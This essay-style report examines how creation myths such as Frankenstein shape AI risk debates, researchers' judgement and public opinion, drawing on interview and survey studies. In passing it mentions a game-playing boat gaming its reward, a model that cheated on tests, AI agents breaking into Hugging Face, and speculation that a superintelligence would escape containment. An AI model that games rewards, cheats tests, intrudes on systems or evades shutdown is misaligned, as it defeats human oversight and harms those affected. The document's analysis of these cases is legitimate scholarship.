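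Sacks accused Anthropic of acting on purpose when he called it a strategy, but he offered no evidence of that. Some evidence supports Clark, who had at least some of these worries nine years before Sacks accused him of spreading fear. In December 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI and it had no chatbot to sell, they published a post about a computer-controlled boat in a racing game. The boat never finished the race because it earned more points by driving in circles and hitting the same high-scoring barrel, even as it caught fire. Amodei said at the time that the boat "explains the safety problem".

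The case that the stories benefit their tellers is stronger. In the same speech, Clark said that Sonnet 4.5 was "excellent at coding" and, a few lines later, offered the model's growing awareness as a reason to be afraid. A customer could take both remarks as praise. He also said that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose", which treats sceptics as people in denial without answering them.

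It's less clear that Anthropic stood to gain from regulation. The disclosure Clark asked for would bind his own company, and whether it would hurt startups more depends on whether a law exempts them. Other AI companies have mostly pushed against regulation. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* describes a meeting in North Carolina in the late summer of 2026, attended by Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, where the US government urged other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI. If fear reliably won companies favourable rules, more of them would presumably be asking for rules.

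The boat is also a good test of concealment, because Clark has told its story in two ways. The 2016 post was called "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild", and people choose reward functions. In the speech, he described the boat as "willing to keep setting itself on fire" to reach its goal. The second version is more memorable, but a listener could easily miss that the researchers had trained the boat to seek points when they wanted it to win a race. Clark did mention the makers, saying that the creature was of our own creation and that he felt a lot of responsibility for his part in it.

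### Resignations and early warnings

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

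Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks said more senior employees tended to be more worried.

This is a good answer to the claim of insincerity, at least for Coxon, because people rarely give up a well-paid job to advertise their former employer. His remark about executives also counts against the claim, and it is the right kind of evidence because it compares private and public statements. But he is one witness to conversations that nobody else can check. Hubinger and Marks risked less by staying, though a statement that the company has no plan would be unusual marketing.

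Coxon's resignation doesn't refute the claim that such warnings benefit AI companies, and may even strengthen it. A warning is more convincing when the speaker has given something up to make it, so if it makes AI sound powerful, his former employers get better publicity than they could buy. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* accepts that Coxon was sincere but criticizes claims like his for inflating what the companies say about their products. Anthropic responded to the warnings by saying that its models had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which is a selling point. But the publicity also alarmed politicians, who can pass laws that cost companies money. Nobody has worked out whether the companies gained overall.

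Older warnings are harder to explain as salesmanship. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) describes spending several months around 2015 listening to people in San Francisco, London and Oxford who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity unless someone put safeguards in place. Their figurehead was Bostrom, a philosopher who ran a research institute, and AI was still "basically an abstract notion". O'Connell didn't believe the warnings, but the people giving them weren't selling chatbots. If Mallaby's account of the AI companies' origins is right, the companies grew out of this fear.

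That rules out the crudest version of the charge, that companies invented the fear to sell a product, but some people may still have gained from it. A philosopher can win readers and research funding without a product, and people may keep repeating a sincere belief partly because it benefits them. Clark wrote, in *Eschatological AI Policy; Virology weapon test; $50m for distributed training*, that many people go into AI policy for "fundamentally eschatological reasons", meaning that they literally think AI could end the world. He has an interest in seeming sincere, but a lobbyist who only wanted to look respectable would be unlikely to invite a comparison with religious beliefs about the end of the world.

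We can't infer much about concealment from this evidence, because a person can sincerely describe a decision as if it were a natural event. Ball says that Amodei, in a recent statement on AI risks, spoke about agents as though they were a natural phenomenon like a virus. But people can warn of extinction without talking this way. Coxon explicitly blamed the companies, accusing them of "racing" and "gambling".

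## The view that the creator's fault is abandonment

Garzón complains that Frankenstein's monster distracts people from the doctor, and many readers of Shelley's novel agree. On the abandonment reading, Victor does wrong by deserting his creature, not by making it. Applied to AI, this reading shifts attention from whether anyone should build such systems to what the builders owe afterwards, and to whom.

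### Victor's conduct in the novel

Victor deserts the creature early in the novel, in Chapter 5 of the 1831 edition. He has worked for nearly two years and has chosen the creature's features for their beauty, but when the creature opens his eyes, Victor runs to his bedroom in disgust. The creature follows him there, grins, makes some sounds and stretches out a hand, and Victor runs again. The next day Victor finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. He doesn't look for the creature or warn anyone.

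The creature has done nothing wrong when Victor abandons him. By his own account, in Chapters 11 to 16, he starts life cold and hungry, and villagers throw stones at him. After the family he has been watching drives him away, he burns down their empty cottage. He then saves a girl from drowning, and a man who sees them together shoots him. He kills Victor's brother William only after this.

When Victor and the creature meet in the Alps in Chapter 10 of Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature offers a bargain: "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine towards you". Victor says he felt for the first time what a creator owes his creature. He agrees to make a companion in Chapter 17, and the creature kills again only after Victor destroys her in Chapter 20. The epigraph to the 1818 edition, from *Paradise Lost*, also suits this reading. In it, Adam asks whether he ever requested his Maker to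 mould him from clay.

But most of the evidence for the creature's early goodness comes from the creature himself, who is trying to persuade Victor to make him a companion. The creature also admits that he exulted over William's body and planted evidence on Justine, a servant who had never harmed him. And Victor has serious reasons for destroying the companion. He doesn't know what her character will be, she hasn't agreed to the creature's promise to leave Europe, and their children might threaten humanity. As he dies, in Chapter 24, Victor says that he was bound to secure his creature's happiness but had a greater duty to his own species. So the novel supports a duty to care for what one has made, but it also contains an argument against making another.

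### From Winner to del Toro

The American political theorist Langdon Winner applied this reading to technology in general in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described Victor Frankenstein as a man who makes something powerful, sends it into the world without considering how it will fit in, and then tries hard to forget it. Winner thought modern societies often do the same, and then feel as though technology were running itself.

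Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, made a similar argument about the environment in his essay "Love Your Monsters" (2012). Latour (2015) recalls that he was comparing people's reactions to ecological trouble with Victor's flight from his creature. In the essay, which Autonomies reposts, he writes that people confuse the monster with its creator. He says their sin was abandoning their technologies, not creating them. In his view, they "failed to love and care for them", as if they had given up on educating their children. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* sets this reading against Elon Musk, who has called AI "our greatest existential threat", and treats his plan to colonize Mars as Victor's flight on a larger scale.

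Latour's critics suspected that his reading was too convenient for people who want to build things. His publisher, the Breakthrough Institute, advertised the essay's implications for controversial new technologies in *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*. In *The “Political Ecology” of Bruno Latour*, Neyrat criticizes him for promoting technological development. In *Love Your Scapegoats*, Clive Hamilton rewrites the plot so that Victor is only an anxious assistant and the true maker is his chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman, who glories in the monster when Victor flees.

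Hamilton's version makes the abandonment reading awkward to apply to AI, because most AI developers look more like his Waldman than like Shelley's Victor. They are proud of their models and attend to them constantly. The reading still applies to them if abandonment means failing to deal with the consequences, since a maker can adore a creation and still leave other people to cope with the damage it does.

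Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame who wrote *Artificial Life After Frankenstein*, takes the comparison with children more literally. In the WBUR radio programme *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (October 2025), she reads the novel as a study of the dangers of child abuse and denies that Shelley was against science. Shelley had lost a premature baby in 1815, the year before she began the book, and dreamed of warming her back to life. Hunt argues that if we think of future intelligent machines as our children, we owe them the conditions they need to develop humanely. She also cites Turing's suggestion, in a 1948 paper, that a machine could be trained as people raise a child. But Turing was suggesting a practical way to produce an intelligent machine and didn't claim that anyone owed it an upbringing.

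The same programme replayed a remark by Guillermo del Toro, whose film of *Frankenstein* had just reached cinemas. He said he wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros", and described Victor as blind, creating something without considering the consequences. The film blames Victor more than the novel does. According to Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment*, del Toro removes the creature's murders and makes Victor responsible for all the crimes.

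By late 2026 the comparison was familiar on opinion pages. In *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, Patricca (2026) retells Victor's desertion of his creature and writes, "We are Victor now". In *AI’s Frankenstein Moment*, Joseph Luzzi (2026) argues more generally that the novel can help us understand and address AI.

### What the reading asks of a developer

If Victor's fault was abandoning the creature, a company that builds an AI system has work to do both before and after release. The view that he should never have made the creature is little help to a company that has already released its system. Each of the duties below corresponds to something Victor fails to do.

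| Duty | What Victor does | What an AI developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Brings the creature to life without knowing what his character will be | Measure how often the system fails and how badly, and hold it back if the results are poor |
| Monitor afterwards | Makes no attempt to find him for well over a year | Track failures in use and report them |
| Repair | Promises a companion, then destroys her | Fix faults, or withdraw the system until it can |
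| Answer for harm | Keeps quiet while a court condemns an innocent woman | Disclose its part in what happened, warn others and compensate victims |

The innocent woman is Justine, who stands trial for William's murder in Chapters 7 and 8. Victor is certain that the creature did it but says nothing because he expects people to think he is mad. The authorities execute her. After several more deaths, Victor finally reports the creature to a magistrate in Geneva. Swissinfo's *Frankenstein* recounts the magistrate's reply that the creature seems to have powers that would defeat all his efforts.

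Drug regulation already imposes duties like these, and *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein’s fateful mistake?* (Greenbaum and Gerstein, 2025) proposes regulating AI the same way. The article, which also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *Fight AI’s Frankenstein fate* (2025), calls for standards for training data, structured tests before AI is used for high-stakes work such as legal research or medical advice, and continuous monitoring after that. Penalties would be graduated. A system with few errors would get extra monitoring, the company would have to fix a system with a higher error rate, and a system with a persistent problem would be taken off the market.

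One of their examples shows who is held responsible at present. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because AI had made up 21 of the 23 case citations in a brief. The lawyer deserved the fine, since checking citations is part of the job. But the developer presumably knew that its product sometimes invents cases, and on the abandonment reading it also bears some responsibility.

Greenbaum and Gerstein also cite Vioxx, an arthritis drug that doubled the risk of heart attacks, and say that monitoring prevented tens of thousands of deaths. But doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million people, so the example also shows that monitoring finds a danger only after it has harmed some people. Withdrawal has limits too, because a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. Greenbaum and Gerstein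 concede that this kind of regulation is expensive and favours large companies, the effect Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking.

Victor also worked alone, so the novel doesn't show how to divide responsibility among several parties. With AI, one company may train a model, a second build it into a product and a third use it on customers. Budde, in *Frankenstein and AI*, complains that no single actor fully owns the consequences and that responsibility weakens as it spreads.

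The case for the duties in the table's last column doesn't depend on Shelley's novel, just as Wiener's warning about machines that follow instructions literally doesn't depend on the story that illustrates it. A product-safety lawyer could have listed the same duties without reading Shelley, and the comparison with drugs supports them better than the novel does. The novel is mainly useful for correcting people who know only the popular myth and think the only decision is whether to build the monster.

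### Whether anyone can raise a machine

One objection is that care makes sense only for a being that can benefit from it. Shelley's creature needs warmth, company and schooling, and he gets worse when people deny him these. Nobody has shown that current AI systems have similar needs, and nothing in METR's account of the model that cheated on its tests suggested loneliness. Del Toro doubts that "ones and zeroes" can acquire what a child gets from emotion and experience. But he compares Victor to technology executives, and that comparison doesn't depend on AI resembling the creature.

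Training resembles upbringing in one respect, because developers choose what to reward. Telling a developer to raise a model well can therefore mean telling it to train the model carefully, which is good advice but doesn't explain how to do it. Latour's version avoids this problem. He was writing about technologies in general, including many that nobody thinks have feelings, so for him loving a technology has to mean staying involved with it. Hunt's version is more demanding and depends on what future machines are like. If one of them could suffer, its maker would owe it something directly.

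A more serious objection is that good care might not be enough. The creature is stronger and faster than Victor, and in Chapter 20 the creature tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master". The creature has promised to be virtuous if Victor makes him happy, but Victor doesn't keep his side of the bargain, so readers never find out whether the promise was sincere. Victor suspects in Chapter 17 that it is a trick, and he cannot check.

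Human parents are usually stronger than their child for years and can correct mistakes during that time. The child then grows up among equals who can restrain him. A developer whose system soon became far more capable than any person would have neither advantage. Christopher DiCarlo, a philosopher who appeared on the WBUR programme with Hunt, said he had once wanted to build such a machine, but in a sealed "box" without access to the whole internet. He expects that a superintelligence would find another source of power before anyone unplugged it. That is speculation, but a developer would need a reason to be confident that it is wrong.

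At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested a different sort of parenthood, in which developers would try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted he didn't know how to build such instincts.

Hunt wants people to be good parents to their machines, in line with the abandonment reading, but Hinton reverses the roles. In Frankenstein, this would mean Victor asking the creature to look after him because it was stronger. Hinton's version at least takes the difference in ability seriously. But a baby, which can make its mother get up at night but can't decide where the family lives, doesn't control her the way an operator controls a machine. Evolution also supplied the mother's instinct, while developers would have to create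 the machine's and check that it worked, so they would still have the first duty.

A maker who takes the duty of care seriously may therefore have to decide not to make something. Greenbaum and Gerstein write that the choice that matters comes after creation, and that the question is no longer whether to build advanced AI. But Victor decides about the companion before she is alive, and his ignorance of her character is a good reason to stop. A developer that can't test a system safely, or couldn't withdraw it after something went wrong, can't carry out the duties in the table. Under the abandonment reading, it shouldn't build that system, which is also what a ban would require.

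### If the system is only a product

If an AI system has no inner life, Victor's duty to his creature has no counterpart in AI, but his duty to Justine does. She dies because he conceals what he knows about a danger he created, and his duty to her would be just as strong if the creature felt nothing. Similarly, drug companies owe the public tests and warnings even though drugs have no feelings.

A maker may bear even more responsibility for a product than for a creature like Shelley's. The creature reasons, makes choices and feels remorse, so he can take some of the blame for his murders. Swissinfo notes that the novel gives no firm answer about who is ultimately responsible, and that no court convicts either Victor or the creature. A product can't feel guilty or pay compensation. If it harms someone, the people who built, sold and used it have to share the blame, even if talk of a creature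 obscures their decisions.

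## Whether the stories help researchers recognise risks

Stories of literal obedience and the abandonment reading of *Frankenstein* both contain advice for researchers, but it is only useful if it helps them notice a danger they would otherwise miss. Wiener is the best single case, since he used "The Monkey's Paw" to make a real argument about machines, but he may have had the argument first and then looked for a story to illustrate it. There isn't much evidence about whether the stories help other scientists, and most of it comes from interviews in which a few volunteers describe themselves.

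Recognising risks also requires telling dangerous projects from safe ones. A story that made researchers worry about every project would help them catch the dangerous ones, but it would also lead them to misjudge the safe ones.

### Twelve scientists on Victor Frankenstein

The most direct evidence comes from *Facing the Pariah of Science* (2019), for which Nagy, Wylie and colleagues emailed 81 scientists at a public research university in the United States and interviewed the 12 who agreed, each for about an hour. All had been researchers for more than ten years, in fields such as cancer biology, genetic engineering and robotics, and four listed AI among their specialities. The paper uses pseudonyms from Shelley's life and novel, calling one AI researcher "Percy" and a microbiologist "Mary".

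Eight of the 12 saw Victor as an irresponsible scientist who loses control of his experiment and creates a monster. Mary said the story was, for her, about unintended consequences, though she didn't remember much of it. "De Lacey", who works on cancer, called it a cautionary tale about arrogance and said scientists who think their work is great can forget the suffering it may cause.

De Lacey's remark supports the view that the stories help researchers recognise risks, because it describes a mistake that De Lacey could make. Many of the other remarks are about other people's mistakes. Eleven of the 12 scientists said that the public relies on images from the media because it lacks scientific expertise. "Robert", who develops devices to treat diseases of the nervous system, avoids the word "cyborg" because it makes people think of a machine that turns on its user. "Henry", a biochemist, complained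 that every cartoon shows scientists trying to take over the world. The risk these scientists had noticed was that the public would misjudge them.

The sample is too small to support percentages. Even if the 12 scientists had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all scientists who hold that view of Victor would run from about 39% to 86%, based on eight out of 12. They weren't a random sample, because 69 of the scientists who got the email didn't take part, and those who agreed to discuss *Frankenstein* for an hour may be fonder of it than most.

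The interviewer also prompted the scientists to connect the story to their work, by asking them to imagine Victor working in their own field and then asking what steps they could take to avoid his mistakes. Their answers show that they can draw a lesson from the story when asked. They don't show whether the scientists think of Victor while planning an experiment, because the study didn't look at any decisions they had made.

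### Victor as a feared self

Nagy and colleagues explain their findings with the psychological idea of a feared self, an image of what a person dreads becoming. The person uses this image as a standard for their own conduct. For example, a trainee doctor might remember a surgeon who never listened to nurses, and watch for the same habit in herself.

Scientists also admire Victor, which makes him an unusual feared self. "Byron", who works on robotics and AI, associated the name Frankenstein with a passion for asking questions and making discoveries. "Agatha", a genetic researcher, thought Victor represented what someone could do outside the institutions that constrain science, though she also saw the danger in that.

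A scientist who fears becoming like Victor Frankenstein can ask how she resembles him and change something if the answer worries her, or she can reassure herself by listing how she differs from him. Nagy and colleagues found signs of this reassurance, which they sum up as "I am not like him" and "I am better than him". They still think that training programmes could use the myth to make scientists reflect on their ethics.

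The two uses can be hard to tell apart. Mary said that Victor seemed afraid of public scrutiny, but that she was certainly not like him and felt obliged to justify her work. That obligation is a standard she could fail to meet. "William", an evolution scientist, said that "we have a much better system now that prevents you from doing harm". That may be true, but it gives him no reason to examine his own project.

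Victor Frankenstein works alone, in secret and without rules, whereas nearly every professional scientist has colleagues and regulations. A researcher could therefore compare herself honestly with Victor, find no resemblance, and still be running a dangerous project. OpenAI, for example, had many staff when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The reading that faults Victor for abandoning his creature sets a harder standard, because a researcher can have colleagues and still fail to meet it.

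Some experts choose carefully among the stories. *Gene drive communication* reports interviews with experts on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Some remembered lurid talk of a "Franken-mosquito", but one thought the Sorcerer's Apprentice was a "very, very apt" story. It suits a technology that may be hard to stop once it has started. But an expert must already understand the hazard to judge how well the story fits. The remark therefore shows that the story is good for describing a risk, but leaves open whether it helps anyone find one.

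### What AI researchers read

A second interview study deals only with AI and addresses a broader question. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022) interviewed 20 practising AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. They describe the study as a pilot and combine its interviews with existing evidence to propose six roles that literature plays in the field. The examples below come from Dillon (2022), *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*.

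| Role of literature | Example |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a cooler interface |
| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to be an expert in cognitive robotics |
| Community formation | A major AI research centre named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks |
| Science communication | Researchers use famous stories as examples, or explain why their work is nothing like them |
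| Ethical thinking | One researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another credited *Madame Bovary* with cultivating an ethical self-consciousness |
| Modelling possible societies | Researchers cited Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy |

Only the last two roles have much to do with noticing risks, and the examples of them aren't creation stories like those of Prometheus or the golem. Dillon's account doesn't mention Prometheus, the golem or Midas. It does mention *Frankenstein*, along with *The Terminator*, but partly as a story that researchers have to deal with when they talk to the public.

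Asimov and Banks each come up more than once, and one researcher took the names of the common areas as a sign that she ought to read both. Dillon suspects that the most influential stories in the field are mainly by white Anglo-American men, and she worries that this shared reading brings some people into the field and keeps others out. Shared reading could also affect which risks researchers notice, since people who have read the same books may think of the same dangers.

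*What Shapes Ethical AI Research?* (2022), a blog post about the study, reports that more than one researcher had read a lot of dystopian fiction and said it had put them off working on facial recognition or other technologies that invade privacy. Its discussion of ethics also includes an episode of *Doctor Who* in which the Doctor has to decide whether to destroy the Daleks, his worst enemies, when a future without them might turn out even worse.

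If the post is accurate, this is the closest either interview study comes to showing a story leading someone to avoid a risk. But the researchers were explaining their own past choices, and they may have had other reasons. By 2022, for instance, newspapers had covered several wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. The fiction was also about what people do with technology, and the lesson of a novel about surveillance doesn't apply to a machine that follows instructions too literally.

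Dillon herself is wary of claims that fiction directly inspired science, which she says are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal, or at least less clear than they seem. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people often credit his stories with inventing it. The same caution applies to claims that a story taught someone to be careful, and to Minsky's memory of what Asimov did for him.

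### Herbert Simon's library

An archive can avoid some of the problems with memory because it contains what a person wrote at the time. For a doctoral dissertation, *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) searched about 37,000 documents from the papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who helped to write the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems. Wiscomb also compared Simon's writing with about 450 books from his library.

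Simon read, loved and translated Greek and Roman tragedies. Wiscomb interprets Simon's first book, *Administrative Behavior*, through those plays and argues that Simon then carried its account of the individual into the Logic Theorist. Simon also sought out the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges to discuss free will. Wiscomb concludes that literature made Simon more open to different methods and deeply shaped his scientific work.

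This is richer evidence than an hour's interview. But the work of anyone who owned hundreds of books will resemble something in them, and a resemblance doesn't show that the idea came from one of those books.

The influence Wiscomb describes is also on how Simon thought about decisions, not danger. Simon translated Greek tragedies, which are full of people whose pride ruins them, and was still overconfident about his own field. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly forty. One bad forecast can't show that the plays had no effect on him, and a mistake about chess harms nobody.

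### The astronomers' stickers

The largest survey of scientists on this subject is about astronomers. *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) describes a poster at Britain's National Astronomy Meeting that invited people to put a sticker in a box. The sticker's vertical position showed whether they loved or loathed science fiction, and its horizontal position whether science fiction had influenced their career or life choices. Of the 239 stickers there by the end of the week, 223 (93%) were on the "love" side and 164 (69%) on the "influenced" side.

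That result is weaker support for the power of stories than it sounds, because many of the 643 people who attended the meeting in person did not respond to the poster. The true figure could be anywhere from 26% (164 out of 643), if none of them had been influenced, to 88%, if all of them had. Stanway thinks that most of them missed the poster, because the hall had about 180 posters and the schedule was crowded. That is plausible, but the rest of the poster was about exploding stars in science fiction, which would attract fans of the genre.

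Liking science may also lead people to become science fiction fans. In an earlier survey of Stanway's research group at Warwick, several people said their interest in science came first. One said that science fiction appeals to the sense of wonder they got from books about the planets at age five. Someone like that might have been just as interested in science without the fiction.

The answers depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they ask about. In *How does science fiction television shape fans' relationships to science?*, Orthia surveyed 575 viewers of *Doctor Who*. According to Stanway, between 75% and 78% of those who answered said the programme had no impact on their education or career choices. The survey covered a single programme, and only 35% of respondents worked in a science-oriented job.

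None of this is about AI or risk, though people sometimes use it as if it were. In TechRadar's *If we don’t like it, we’ll kill it*, Dave Bradley, co-author of a 2026 book on myths and AI, cites the astronomers as evidence that science fiction influences "the people who go on to build the future". But astronomers mostly observe things that already exist, and a story that draws people into a profession may not help them see its dangers.

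Bradley also says that Pete Bonasso, of the company TRACLabs, has credited HAL 9000 as an inspiration for his work on AI systems for NASA. HAL is the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of the crew. "Inspiration" could mean that Bonasso learned from the film what to avoid, or just that he wanted a computer that could run a spaceship.

### Researchers who grew up with other stories

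If the stories affect how researchers judge risk, researchers who grew up with different stories should judge it differently. People often claim this about Japan, but MacDorman did not find a difference between Japanese and American university staff in their attitudes to robots. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because attitudes to robots are not the same as judgements about the risks of one's own research.

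The stories may not differ enough between countries to make a test possible. Seven of the 12 scientists in the American study thought the Frankenstein myth expressed a general distrust of science and was part of a universal narrative. Mary said that every country has some version of the fear of scientists. If she is right, no country can serve as the comparison group. But she and the others were biologists and engineers, not experts on folklore. Cave and Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023), on how different cultures see intelligent machines, is a better place to look for differences between the stories. Finding out whether any differences affect researchers' judgement would still take a separate study.

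Researchers also know films and books from other countries. A researcher in Tokyo may have seen *The Terminator* as a teenager, and one in Boston may have watched *Astro Boy*. If Dillon is right that Anglo-American science fiction dominates the reading of AI researchers in Britain, people from different countries could pick up much the same stories when they join the profession. A survey that compared researchers by nationality would then miss any effect of the stories on how well they recognise risks.

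Even a clear difference between countries could have another cause. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, based on interviews with AI researchers, reports that they hardly ever worry about AI risk unless they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of what people can). Those who expect it sooner are more interested in working on safety.

Suppose that in two countries, 60% of the researchers who expect AGI soon are worried, and 20% of the rest. Suppose also that 70% of researchers in the first country expect it soon, but only 30% in the second. Then:

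worried in the first country = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

worried in the second country = 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

The gap is 16 percentage points, although the stories had no direct effect on worry in either country. Childhood stories might have affected when people expect AGI, but so might their employer, their speciality or how much computing power they have. Researchers in different countries may also mean different things by "risk", and some may not feel free to criticise a technology their government is promoting.

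Even with better statistics, a survey of how worried people are couldn't show whether the stories help them recognise risks. Suppose that people who grew up with *Frankenstein* were more worried because of it. Someone who thinks the stories are useful warnings would say that those people had recognised a danger, while LeCun would say that they had picked up an unfounded fear. The survey result would be the same whichever of them was right.

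### A study that could settle the matter

A better study would measure whether researchers are right, using cases where the answer is known. Investigators could pick several hundred AI researchers at random from the author lists of major conferences, and pay them well enough that it wasn't mainly science-fiction fans who took part. They would then assign each person at random to read one of four short texts:

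1. "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which the apprentice can't stop the broom.
2. The story of Midas, whose wish leaves out something he needs.
3. A plain report of real software failures of both kinds, without any magic.
4. Something unrelated, of the same length.

Everyone would then review a set of project plans, presented as a separate task, and say which they would hold back and why. Some plans would have no way to stop the system, some would give it a goal that left out something important, and the rest would be sound.

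The investigators would need to count false alarms as well as successes. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called *d′*:

d′ = z(share of faulty plans flagged) − z(share of sound plans flagged)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. A higher *d′* means people are better at telling faulty plans from sound ones. The invented results below illustrate why this matters.

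| Invented result | Faulty plans flagged | Sound plans flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |
| A story that only makes readers warier | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| A story that helps readers recognise risks | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |

In the second row, readers catch many more of the faulty plans than people who read the unrelated text, but only because they object to more plans of every kind. They are slightly worse at distinguishing faulty plans from sound ones.

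Comparing readers of the two stories would also test whether a story's content matters. If it does, readers of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" should be especially good at noticing a missing off switch, and readers of the Midas story at noticing a badly chosen goal. If both groups improved equally on everything, the stories would merely have made readers more cautious in general. If the plain report worked just as well, engineers could get the same benefit without the myths.

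The study would need to be much bigger than the existing ones. If each person judged one faulty plan, it would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of faults people catch. It would need fewer people if each reviewed several plans. To learn about real decisions, the investigators could check the participants' own project documents a year later for stopping procedures and tests, rather than rely on the participants' memories.

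University courses would be an easier place to start, because some teachers already use fiction this way. Three academics who taught a class on science fiction and computer ethics argue that an alien setting lets students approach a dilemma without their usual political preconceptions, according to Gizmodo. They also say that students like the class, which is a good reason to offer it but doesn't show what students learn. AIhub describes a computing ethics textbook that includes an anthology of science-fiction stories, and *Frankenstein; or, the modern Prometheus* recommends Shelley's novel for discussing the limits of biomedical research. A department that runs several sections of the same course could randomly choose which sections read the stories, then give every section the same project plans to review. Students know less than working researchers about how projects go wrong, though,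 so they may have more to learn from the stories.

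## Whether the stories change what audiences believe

Creation stories could affect audiences even if they do little for researchers. Many participants in this dispute assume they do. Experts at the Royal Society's workshops thought that stories influence how the public receives AI, McCauley told his correspondents that Hollywood was fuelling a fear of robots, and Ball objects to calling a model "rogue" because he thinks the word misleads. But Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) say in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that complaints about human-sounding language often rest on the "largely unexamined" assumption that it changes how people see AI.

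Several groups have run experiments that give people different descriptions of AI and then ask their opinions of it. The descriptions are mostly plain sentences or news articles, and none includes a researcher comparing his own work to Prometheus or a golem, so the experiments test the power of the myths only indirectly.

### What people think of first

In March 2020 the research organization NORC asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) sorted the answers in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly half were general remarks about science and technology, most often about robots. Another 9% mentioned benefits, 11% mentioned science fiction, and 13% used what communication researchers call a Pandora's box frame, which presents a technology as releasing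 harms that nobody can take back.

That label covers a wide range of worries. Only 56 people, or 3% of the sample, mentioned the end of the world or AI taking over. Others in the same category were worried about surveillance or losing their jobs, which people can fear without the influence of myths. The most frequently named works of fiction were *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, the film *A.I.* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

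Only about 2% of the British respondents in *Scary Robots* mentioned fiction, compared with 11% in the American survey. The gap may be due to the wording of the questions, since the British survey asked people to describe AI and the American one asked for their first thought. Someone can think of the Terminator first and still know that it's a poor description of AI.

After adjusting for politics, education and other differences, Brewer and colleagues found that people whose answers fitted the Pandora's box frame were less supportive of AI than others, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. People who mentioned science fiction were about as supportive as people who didn't. A film can evidently be the first thing someone associates with AI without determining their opinion of it.

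Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. (In the Prometheus myth the thief is the maker. Here it is the machine.)

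If the public heard "god" as a warning about hubris, we would expect people who use the word to trust AI less. The result fits better with Bender and Hanna's complaint that talk of godlike machines flatters the people who sell them. But people who already trust AI may choose grander comparisons, and we can't tell from a survey whether the trust or the comparison came first.

Cheng and colleagues also estimate that the metaphors became 41% warmer and 34% more human-like over the period, which came after Hinton left Google to warn about AI and included the meeting where a senator collected estimates of p(doom). People warmed to AI despite the warnings, but many were also trying chatbots for the first time, so the warnings may still have slowed the change.

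### A sentence about the end of humanity

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within the same March 2020 survey. All respondents first read a definition of AI, which said that people sometimes describe it as "computers being able to think for themselves". What else each respondent read was assigned at random.

| Text after the definition | People | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
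|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 469 | 2.50 |
| Social progress: some say that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems" | 504 | 2.59 |
| Pandora's box: some say that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both, in random order | 473 | 2.55 |

The support score averages three answers, about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. People who read the hopeful sentence scored 0.18 points higher than people who read the frightening one. To judge the size of such a gap, researchers divide it by the spread of individual answers:

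*d* = difference between the averages / standard deviation

Bingaman and colleagues report a *d* of 0.17, which is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time.

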